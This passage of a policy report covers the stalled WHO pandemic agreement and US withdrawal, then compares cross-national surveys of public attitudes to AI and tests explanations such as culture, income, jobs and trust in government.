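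Italy was the first European country that COVID-19 overwhelmed, and pictures of army trucks carrying coffins out of Bergamo frightened people across Europe. Five years later, under a different government, Italy abstained on the WHO pandemic agreement, citing the need to protect national sovereignty. The negotiators had tried to remove that worry by giving the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

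Developing countries were more concerned about money and medicine. They resisted strict duties to monitor animal diseases unless they got help paying for the monitoring. They also remembered that by the end of 2021, when rich countries were giving third vaccine doses, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a first.

This grievance is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia, which then had more deaths from bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to the WHO. It had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Being the country hit hardest made Indonesia less willing to share, because the samples were its only bargaining power.

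The Pandemic Agreement tries to settle the matter with an exchange called pathogen access and benefit-sharing. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. Participating drug companies could use them, and in a pandemic would make about 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The WHO would distribute these according to need.

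Negotiators left the details to an annex, which they were supposed to finish by May 2026, but they missed that deadline. In June WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish the work. At talks in September, countries were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, what a government must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should handle the material, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Ramakrishnan wrote the report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

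These technical questions reflect a dispute about who has to trust whom. Many developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts before using the data, because a government that hands over a virus first has to trust that the vaccines will follow. Countries with large drug industries worry that such conditions would slow research and keep companies away.

The two sides also disagree about how fast to move. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush when so much was at stake, while one of the agreement's original negotiators warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that delay was dangerous. In November the member states reaffirmed their commitment to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*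 (2026). Nearly seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan, the agreement doesn't bind any country, because countries can't sign it until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

### Why the United States left the WHO

More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and American governments have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Donald Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2021, and his officials helped negotiate the Pandemic Agreement and the amendments to the International Health Regulations that the Assembly adopted in 2024. Trump gave notice again on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and pulled American negotiators out of the pandemic talks. That July his government rejected the amendments, saying they threatened American sovereignty.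 The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

In his order, Trump accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and giving in to political pressure from its members. He also complained that China, with far more people, contributed nearly 90% less than the United States. That figure compares total payments, and most of the American money was voluntary. The two countries' compulsory dues were much closer.

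China, whose early secrecy did much to start the argument, supported the Pandemic Agreement and in May 2025 promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. The American withdrawal gave China an easy opportunity to gain influence, and the agreement does not let outsiders inspect Chinese laboratories. China's support is therefore weak evidence that its leaders fear pandemics more than American leaders do.

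## How do publics differ in what they fear from AI?

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew Research Center published surveys of opinion about AI less than a week apart. Each covered 37 countries, and their findings seemed to disagree. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality, and rising concern in some countries.

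Both could easily be right, because someone who enjoys using a chatbot may also expect it to put their neighbour out of work. The two surveys also roughly agree about where people worry most. Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*), and Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income ones. Otherwise, a country's rank depends heavily on the question and on who answers it.

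### Concern, excitement and expected benefits

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans, conducted that June. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

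In Pew's survey, Americans and Italians were the most concerned, at 50% each, and South Koreans the least, at 16%. Few South Koreans were mainly excited either (22%), and 61% chose the middle answer. Still, South Korea and Israel were the only countries surveyed where excitement was more common than concern. Pew didn't survey China.

Offering a middle answer changes survey results a great deal. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's latest American figures, 37% chose the middle answer, while 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. All five surveys still found more Americans negative than positive, so wording alone can't explain American pessimism.

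*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked how the benefits of AI, or of a particular use such as healthcare, compared with the risks "for you personally". More than 48,000 people in 47 countries answered between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Overall, 42% said the benefits outweighed the risks. The figure was 74% in Nigeria, 69% in China (where respondents may not have answered candidly), 35% in the United States and 30% in Australia.

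The same survey also asked how concerned people were about 13 specific AI risks. On average, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned. Expectations differed more, with 79% in advanced economies and 90% in emerging ones expecting benefits from AI. Much of the disagreement between countries therefore seems to be about what people stand to gain. Gaskell made a similar argument about GM food.

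The share of people concerned about AI ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece, a much narrower range than for the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Concern looks similar across countries partly because the researchers counted both moderately and extremely concerned people as concerned, which puts nearly every country near the top of the scale.

Surveys also show conflicting trends. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% in two years. In Brazil it fell from 71% to 44%, which is very fast for a lasting national attitude. Yet the polling company Ipsos found opinion improving when it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports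 that 59% of them thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. In Germany the share had risen by 12 percentage points since 2022.

Ipsos asked about "products and services", which probably made people think of translation apps more than of AI as a new kind of power in the world. In the same survey, 52% said such products made them nervous. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

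### Why Italy appears at both ends of the ranking

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* drew on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from "very serious" to "not at all serious". The published figures cover only Gen Z, people born from about 1997 onwards. Among them, 40% in the United States and India called the dangers very serious, compared with 13% in Italy and China.

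Italy tied for first in concern in Pew's survey of adults but was close to the bottom of this ranking. India moved almost as far in the other direction.

| Country | More concerned than excited, adults (Poushter and colleagues) | Benefits outweigh risks, adults (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Dangers "very serious", Gen Z (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 41% | 13% |
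| Australia | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Brazil | 48% | 44% | 23% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 37% | 30% |
| Germany | 29% | 37% | 24% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 12% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 74% | 28% |
| India | 19% | 55% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 49% | 21% |
| China | – | 69% | 13% |

Italy and India are extreme cases of a general problem. Across the 22 countries that Pew and GlobeScan both cover, the correlation between the measures in the first and last columns is almost exactly zero. Leaving out Italy and India raises it only to about 0.3. Pew's figures fit KPMG's better. Across the 23 countries they share, the correlation is about −0.5, so where more people are concerned, fewer tend to think the benefits outweigh the risks.

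Age is the obvious explanation for Italy's concern. Poushter and colleagues found that older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, and Italy has one of the world's oldest populations. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) found concern rising among the young, so the age pattern may be weakening in the United States. If so, Italy would look less worried, and the United States more worried, in a survey of Gen Z than in a survey of all adults.

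But age can't explain everything. The KPMG survey covered adults of all ages, and Italy still came out almost exactly at the overall average and less pessimistic than the United States. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* also found the English-speaking countries more negative than the Western European ones, a group that included Italy.

The wording and context of the questions probably explain a good part of the difference. An Italian who is slightly worried about AI and not at all excited by it would tell Pew that she was more concerned than excited, but tell GlobeScan that the dangers were "somewhat serious". She would count towards Italy's 50% in Pew's survey but not its 13% in GlobeScan's. GlobeScan also asked about AI in a list with other global problems, and people who have just been thinking about something worse may rate AI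 lower.

Sampling error also affects these figures, though it matters less. GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people per market on average. If a fifth of them were Gen Z, each figure would rest on roughly 200 people, and the margin of error would be about 5 points for Italy and 7 for the United States. That is far too small to explain the gap between Italy's 13% and the United States' 40%, but it makes the ranking of countries with similar figures unreliable.

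### Online samples and translated answers

Online surveys can misrepresent opinion in poorer countries, as India's figures show. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that 35% had heard nothing about AI, while another 19% couldn't or wouldn't say how much they had heard. When asked about concern and excitement, 26% gave no answer. Excluding those people raises the share who were mainly concerned only from 19% to about 26%, so their missing answers don't explain why that share is so low. GlobeScan's online survey could reach only Indians with internet access, and its published figures cover only the young among them. These are the people most likely to have opinions about AI and to be competing for the jobs it may affect.

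The KPMG survey was also online, and Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, which is partly reassuring. But Nigerians with little schooling who fill in online questionnaires probably differ from those who have never used the internet, and adjusting for education can't correct for that.

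Online polling probably exaggerates enthusiasm in poorer countries, since Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. But they still found less concern in Nigeria and India, where they interviewed people face to face, than in most of the rich countries. Online polling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between rich and poor countries, though the size of that gap is much less certain.

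Pew interviewed Italians by telephone, while nearly all the Americans answered on a screen. People may admit to different feelings when talking to a stranger, and they may choose different answers when they hear the options than when they read them. The tie between Italy and the United States at 50% is therefore less exact than it looks.

Translation also makes answers harder to compare across countries. The Italian word *preoccupato* can mean both "concerned" and "worried", and in English "worried" is usually stronger. A careful translator can reduce such differences, but no two languages have exactly matching words for anxiety. People also use rating scales differently. Respondents in some countries readily choose the ends of a scale, while those in others, often in East Asia, tend to stay near the middle. Counting only "very serious" answers would make the second group look less worried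 than it is, which may partly explain why Japan is at the bottom of GlobeScan's figures.

A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing answers within each country. If Japanese respondents rarely call anything "very serious", the researcher could check whether they say it more often about AI than about climate change. The general sensitivity to risk that Sjöberg found in California suggests that comparing answers this way would make a big difference.

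Asking people to pick their main worries from a list avoids the need for a scale. Public First, a British research company, did this in 2026 with more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). But the answers then depend on what other problems people face. A Pole with a war next door may not pick AI, yet fear it as much as a Canadian who does.

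Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam and India were among the most positive, although almost half of Brazilians had told Pew a year earlier that they were mainly concerned about AI.

### Jobs, privacy and misinformation

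Survey questions about particular uses of AI are less vague than questions about "AI" in general. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from the International Social Survey Programme, which uses the same questions in many countries. Across 29 countries, about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars, but not about surgery. Filipinos were the most worried about all three, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI is mainly found in rich countries.

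Differences between countries accounted for 5 to 7% of the variation in these answers. That is about the same as in the invented example of countries A and B, so differences of this size could still decide a referendum. Latré and colleagues found a much larger share, a fifth, for support for nuclear power. The two studies used different questions and methods, but their results suggest that countries differ less in their views of AI than in their views of nuclear power, which people have had much longer to argue about.

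Fear of unemployment is common almost everywhere, though how common depends on whether a survey asks what people expect or what they worry about. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In an Ipsos survey cited by Stanford HAI, 67% of Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60% of Nigerians and Indians expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

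Job loss is a more prominent worry in some emerging economies. The KPMG survey found that the top concern in almost every country was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, such as being unable to speak to a person when something goes wrong. The exceptions were China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss came first or tied for first. People in emerging economies were also more likely to say they had already experienced or seen job losses from AI (46%, against 34% in advanced economies).

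Nigerians can expect AI to create jobs overall and still fear losing their own. Losing a job is also worse where the state offers little support to the unemployed. A government that looked only at whether its voters expect AI to create jobs could badly underestimate how much they worry about losing theirs.

Other fears differed less between countries. Overall, 85% of people in the KPMG survey were at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity, and 82% each about misinformation and about losing privacy or intellectual property. Biased treatment and environmental damage each concerned just under 70%, and one or the other ranked last in every country. If national cultures led people to fear very different things from AI, the ranking should vary more.

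### Who asks about catastrophe?

Most of these surveys don't ask about the dangers often discussed in international AI safety talks. Pew asked people about AI in daily life, and Ipsos asked whether AI products make them nervous. The 13 risks in the KPMG survey include "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", but not war, human extinction or AI systems that people can no longer control. GlobeScan's phrase "the dangers of artificial intelligence" could include all or none of these. A student in Delhi and a student in Ohio may both call those dangers very serious, with one thinking of exams and entry-level jobs and the other of killer robots.

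Public First's survey found that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. GZERO Media reported that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, but it gave no country figures for that fear. Its national comparisons cover whether people think AI will be good or bad for society, and people in a country could be pessimistic about that purely because they fear job losses.

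Little academic research compares how much people in different countries fear losing control of AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. They were surprised that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was almost absent from the surveys and experiments. About 28% of the publications concerned the United States, and only about 10% compared countries. Germans, for example, are more likely than South Koreans to be mainly concerned about having AI in their daily lives, but it is unclear whether they are also more afraid of losing control of it.

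## Do past disasters or cultural traits explain the differences over AI?

If some countries are warier than others of new technology in general, countries where more people distrust genetically modified (GM) food should also tend to worry more about AI. Two Pew surveys allow a rough test. For *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020), Pew Research Center asked adults in 20 countries and territories whether GM foods were safe to eat. A median of 48% thought they were unsafe, 13% thought they were safe, and 37% said they didn't know enough to judge. In 2025, Pew asked people in 15 of these countries about their concern and excitement over AI.

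The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2020) and *Topline questionnaire* (2025). Pew did not compare the two surveys, so the ranks and correlations are this report's own calculations from Pew's figures. Rank 1 is the most worried country, and tied countries share the average of their ranks.

| Country | GM foods unsafe, 2019–20 | Rank | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
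|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 67% | 1 | 37% | 8 | 49 |
| Italy | 62% | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| India | 58% | 3 | 19% | 14 | 121 |
| South Korea | 57% | 4 | 16% | 15 | 121 |
| France | 54% | 5 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Brazil | 49% | 6 | 48% | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 48% | 7 | 29% | 12 | 25 |
| Spain | 47% | 8 | 39% | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| Canada | 39% | 9 | 45% | 5 | 16 |
| United States | 38% | 10 | 50% | 1.5 | 72.25 |
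| Sweden | 34% | 11 | 31% | 11 | 0 |
| Japan | 32% | 12 | 28% | 13 | 1 |
| Australia | 31% | 13.5 | 49% | 3 | 110.25 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 13.5 | 39% | 6.5 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 29% | 15 | 34% | 10 | 25 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences between each country's two ranks add up to 612. For 15 countries, the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 612) / (15 × 224) = −0.09, or −0.10 after adjusting for ties. How a country felt about GM food is therefore almost no help in predicting how it ranks on AI.

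India and South Korea lower the figure the most. Without them it rises to 0.17, which is still weak. The figure is −0.12 when only people who had an opinion about GM food are counted.

Fifteen countries are too few to rule out a modest link. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.45, and a researcher would need about 85 countries for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. But the strong link that a general national fear of technology would produce looks unlikely.

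The two questions also measure different things: views on a food's safety, on which scientists largely agree, and mixed feelings towards a technology whose dangers experts still dispute. The five-year gap and the change of wording might have hidden a real link. Other questions in the 2019–20 survey give some idea of how much a survey that old can predict.

| Answer in 2019–20 | Rank correlation with concern about AI in 2025 |
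|---|---|
| GM foods are unsafe | −0.10 |
| Opposes using more nuclear power | 0.16 |
| Developing AI has been bad for society | 0.44 |
| Using robots to automate jobs has been bad for society | 0.62 |
| Trusts the national government to do what is right | −0.52 |

With 15 countries, a correlation has to be at least about 0.52 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the correlation for robots clearly meets that threshold, and with five tests there is a fair chance that one would meet it by luck. Still, earlier views of automation and of government predict today's concern about AI much better than earlier views of GM food or nuclear power do.

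### Japan and the United States

Japan is the hardest case to explain if disasters leave a lasting fear of technology. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, a chemical factory poisoned thousands of people with mercury around Minamata from the 1950s, and the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in 2011. In 2019–20, 68% of Japanese people opposed using more nuclear power, but only 17% thought using robots to automate jobs had been bad for society, the lowest share of the 20 places Pew surveyed. In 2025, only 28% were mainly concerned about AI.

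That 28% probably understates Japanese unease, because another 55% said they were equally concerned and excited. Together the two groups make up 83%, not far below the American 88%. But combining them in every country doesn't help the hypothesis, because the correlation with fear of GM food falls to −0.25.

Disasters may well make people fear only technologies they see as similar, which would explain why the Japanese oppose reactors but not robots. If so, past disasters would predict attitudes to AI only if people think of AI as something like a bomb or a reactor, and in 2025 most people probably thought of it as something like a chatbot.

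Japan's shrinking workforce seems a better explanation for its calm, because AI that replaces workers is less threatening where employers can't find enough of them. In an experiment, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, gave people expert information about generative AI. In Japan, each one-point rise in the replacement people expected within a year raised their intention to use generative AI at work by 4.9 percentage points.

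The United States presents the opposite puzzle. More Americans thought GM food unsafe (38%) than safe (27%), but they were less worried about it than most and are now among the most worried about AI. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom show the same pattern. On average, 35% of people in these four countries thought GM food unsafe, compared with 49% in the other eleven. Concern about AI averages 46% in the four countries and 33% in the other eleven.

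Individualism doesn't easily explain this. Wu and Zhong found that people in individualistic countries generally see less risk in everyday dangers, and these four countries are among the most individualistic in the world. China is much less individualistic, but twice as many Chinese as Americans said in KPMG's poll that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If individualism makes people less worried about AI, something else must outweigh its effect.

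American opinion has also changed quickly. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Past disasters and basic culture can't explain the rise, because the country's history of disasters was the same in both years and its culture can't have changed much. Either might still help explain why Americans reacted so badly to AI once they began to notice it.

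### Studies that look for culture directly

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as create jobs or regard humans as a threat. They judged how likely, risky and beneficial each outcome was, and how good or bad it was overall.

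On a scale from −100 to 100, the Germans rated the statements' risk at 18 on average, and the Chinese rated it at 4. The Chinese also saw more benefit (22 against 7), and their overall verdict was positive (20), while the Germans' was negative (−12). The Germans' verdicts depended about twice as much on perceived benefits as on perceived risks, but the Chinese weighed the two about equally. If that is right, the Germans were more negative because they saw more risk and less benefit, not because they were less willing to accept risk in return for a benefit.

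This is weak evidence about two countries with about 1.5 billion people between them. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most were young graduates or students. Women made up most of the Chinese group but not of the German one. Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each one. Some results look like noise, such as the Germans giving one of their highest risk scores to AI increasing social justice. The two groups did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

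Brauner and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cornelia Sindermann and others, which found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but confirmed no difference in how much they feared it. They also cite a 2025 survey in 20 countries that included Hofstede's scores and found that sex, age and education mainly explained attitudes to AI.

Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, tested whether people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance worry more about AI. They used a November 2019 Eurobarometer survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries, whose Hofstede scores for uncertainty avoidance run from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland. People in higher-scoring countries were more likely to worry that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to and make it unclear who was responsible for an accident,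 but they were no more likely to worry about discrimination.

People with these worries more often wanted the government to step in, so Wilczek and colleagues conclude that uncertainty avoidance indirectly increases support for regulation. But they found no overall link between a country's uncertainty avoidance score and support for government regulation. Support for letting the industry regulate itself was higher in countries with higher scores, which is the opposite of what a theory of cautious cultures would suggest.

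The links to worry are also fragile. Before adjustment, the correlation between a country's score and worry about having nobody to complain to was only 0.02. It became clearer after the researchers controlled for type of media system, which sorted the ten countries into five pairs, such as Denmark with Sweden and Italy with France. The adjusted result therefore depends entirely on differences within pairs. The United Kingdom and Ireland, one of the pairs, have the same score, which leaves four comparisons between neighbours, and many other things could explain those differences.

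Uncertainty avoidance explains concern about AI no better outside Europe. Japan and South Korea have some of the world's higher scores for it, yet their publics are among the least concerned in Pew's survey. Americans and Australians are much more concerned, although their countries score much lower.

### Is it income?

Rich countries are usually more pessimistic about AI than poor ones. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists discuss public questions, compared Ipsos's figures with national income. In every country with an income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich ones such as the United States, Switzerland and Norway. Singapore, though rich, was very optimistic.

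The same article summarises a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries expected AI to do less for the economy. The study suggests three possible reasons. Poor countries may see AI as a way to modernise and make up for a lack of skilled staff, while rich countries already have skilled staff who could lose their jobs. Workers in rich countries have more experience of information technology and may know more about what can go wrong. Generative AI mostly automates office and service work, which is more common in rich economies. The Economics Observatory warns that these explanations are hard to test.

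A survey for the UN's 2025 Human Development Report gives some support to the first reason. About a fifth of respondents were already using AI, whatever their country's level of development, according to Brookings' *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* But about two-thirds of those outside the most developed countries expected to use it for purposes such as education. AI tutoring and medical advice are more valuable to people who can't easily see a human tutor or doctor.

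Income explains hope about AI better than it explains fear, though. In Pew's survey, Israel, South Korea, Japan and Germany are rich and relatively unconcerned, while Brazil is much poorer and among the most concerned. Among the young people GlobeScan surveyed, 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa and 34% in Kenya called the dangers of AI very serious, far more than in most of Europe.

Economic growth might matter more than wealth, because people whose lives have improved alongside new technology have reason to expect further improvement. This would fit China and South Korea. But Italy and Japan have both grown very slowly since the 1990s, and Italians are almost twice as likely as the Japanese to be mainly concerned about AI.

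### Is it jobs?

The correlation of 0.62 suggests that people worry most about AI where they already disliked automation. But this is partly one attitude predicting a similar one, a weakness that also made the psychometric approach look better than cultural theory. The correlation doesn't show that people worry more where AI puts more jobs at risk.

Evidence on actual exposure is mixed. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them personally, and 82% were satisfied with their jobs. Only 14% of British respondents expected ordinary people to benefit from AI's economic effects. Denmark and Britain are both rich service economies, so neither income nor the kind of work people do is likely to explain the whole difference. Danes have generous unemployment benefits and retraining, which may make losing a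 job less frightening, but with only four countries we can't separate the effect of these policies from Denmark's other differences.

Indians in the same survey were optimistic about AI, yet 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. This may be why Indians appear calm in Pew's survey but alarmed in GlobeScan's.

In the United States, fear of losing one's own job can't explain much of the concern about AI, at least in 2025. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* found that only 5% of American workers were worried about losing their job to AI in December 2024. Six months later, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. They may have been worried about other people's jobs, their children's prospects or something unrelated to work.

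The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a survey of more than 11,000 adults that found remarkably similar divisions over AI in eight European countries, including Germany, Poland, Italy and the United Kingdom. If national culture shaped these divisions, they should differ from country to country. The average level of fear may still differ, but the survey suggests that the same personal circumstances lie behind much of that fear in all eight.

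In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each country about AI taking on six occupations. People were more afraid when they thought a job needed psychological qualities that AI lacked. For example, someone might fear an AI carer because they believe that a good carer must be warm and a machine can't be. The same pattern predicted which occupations caused more fear in which countries. Culture could still matter by shaping what people expect of a carer or a judge, but its effect would vary by job, and a single national score for fear of AI would miss that variation.

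### Is it trust in government?

Trust explains the differences over AI somewhat better than most of the alternatives. In 2025 Pew Research Center also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did and 19% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 22% and 47% in Greece. Across all 25 countries the rank correlation between trust and concern is −0.44 (again an original calculation), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −0.06. Australia fits this pattern badly, with high trust and high concern, and so does Japan, with fairly low levels of both.

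The direction of causation is uncertain, because someone who thinks AI is harmless may also think it is easy to regulate. But general trust in government, which Pew measured five years earlier, shows a similar correlation (−0.52) across the 15 countries in both surveys. That earlier survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions of ChatGPT can't have influenced the answers.

Trust in a government to regulate AI may reflect the country's risk culture or just who is in office. In a survey from March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. If an election can reverse those figures, they are weak evidence about American culture.

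The type of government may matter too. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares KPMG's figures for 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. After adjusting for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, a democracy score five points higher went with answers 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for individualism made little difference. Democracy alone accounted for 35–40% of the extra enthusiasm in emerging economies.

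Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to decisions they can't question may object less to machines they can't question. A simpler explanation is that people in authoritarian countries are careful about criticising a technology their government promotes. The result held when China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were excluded, which makes it less likely that such caution explains all of it. But the fullest analysis uses 11 predictors for only 47 countries, so the estimates could easily change if the researchers chose different predictors.

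### Newspapers, films and robots

Media coverage could produce national differences that look cultural. Brauner and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese outlets present AI as innovative and broadly good, while German outlets pay more attention to privacy and fakes. They also cite a 2019 study of China in which people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI, but no fewer risks. The effect was weaker among those who felt AI affected them personally. So favourable coverage may make people more hopeful about AI without making them less afraid of it, which is the pattern Sindermann found when comparing the two countries.

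Shared media might also explain why the English-speaking countries resemble each other. Australians, Britons and Canadians read American news and follow arguments among American technology companies. But the four countries share much else, including legal traditions and a similar economic model, and four countries are too few to tell which factor explains the resemblance.

There is little evidence either way for the popular explanation that Japanese attitudes come from growing up with friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, while Americans grow up with *The Terminator*. In Pew's 2019–20 survey, 68% of Japanese people and 66% of Swedes thought that using robots to automate jobs had been good for society, although Sweden has no equivalent of Astro Boy. *The Terminator* and its sequels were also popular in Japan.

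### How could researchers separate culture from circumstances?

Comparing more countries would help, but culture, income, government and media vary together, so even 100 countries might not be enough to separate their effects. A better approach is to compare people who share some of these things but not others.

A researcher could repeat Wu and Zhong's test with questions about AI among migrants, such as people in Canada whose families came from China, India, Italy and Japan. Migrants' children would be especially informative, since most have never worked or voted in the country of origin. The researcher would have to ask what news they follow, because a family in Canada may still get its news from Chinese television.

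The closest existing study is *My Boss the Computer* (2021), which asked 1,015 international students from 48 countries about AI that manages workers and monitors their emotions. About 64% of the Japanese students had a trusting attitude, compared with 56% of the South Koreans and 42% of the Chinese. Yet in national surveys the Chinese are much more positive about AI than the Japanese. Perhaps Chinese optimism depends on conditions in China and weakens abroad. But students who go abroad aren't typical of their countries, the question was about an unpopular use of AI, and the study predates ChatGPT.

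Another test is to compare regions within one country. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss people live under the same federal government, sometimes in the same canton, and have similar incomes. If they differed over AI in the way that France and Germany do, national laws and wealth could not be the reason. But language also determines which newspapers people read, so this comparison can't separate the effect of culture from that of the media.

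A researcher could test whether past disasters affect attitudes to AI by comparing people who lived in different parts of Germany or Sweden during the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Rain in the days after the explosion brought down far more radioactive material on some districts than on others. Where it rained was close to random, so the people in these districts should otherwise be much alike. If those from the districts with more fallout are now more afraid of AI, the accident is probably the cause. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because everybody in both countries saw the same frightening news.

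The first serious AI accident would test this more directly. Bauer and colleagues found that countries reacted to Fukushima much as they had to Chernobyl. If that reflects a general national sensitivity to disaster, opinion should also turn against AI most sharply in countries such as Italy. Before the accident, researchers would need to ask the same questions in many countries and publish their predictions.

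## What do leaders in China and the United States fear from AI?

In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" of AI. Two months later Donald Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi sounds more worried than Trump, even though the Chinese public is among the world's most optimistic about AI and the American public is among the least. This suggests that leaders don't simply share their people's fears.

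"Control" has several meanings in Chinese politics, and Trump too was expressing a fear, that of losing to China.

### What does Xi mean by control?

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said that AI must stay "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the Berlin-based specialist Rebecca Arcesati wrote that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger of AI in particular. In January he had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

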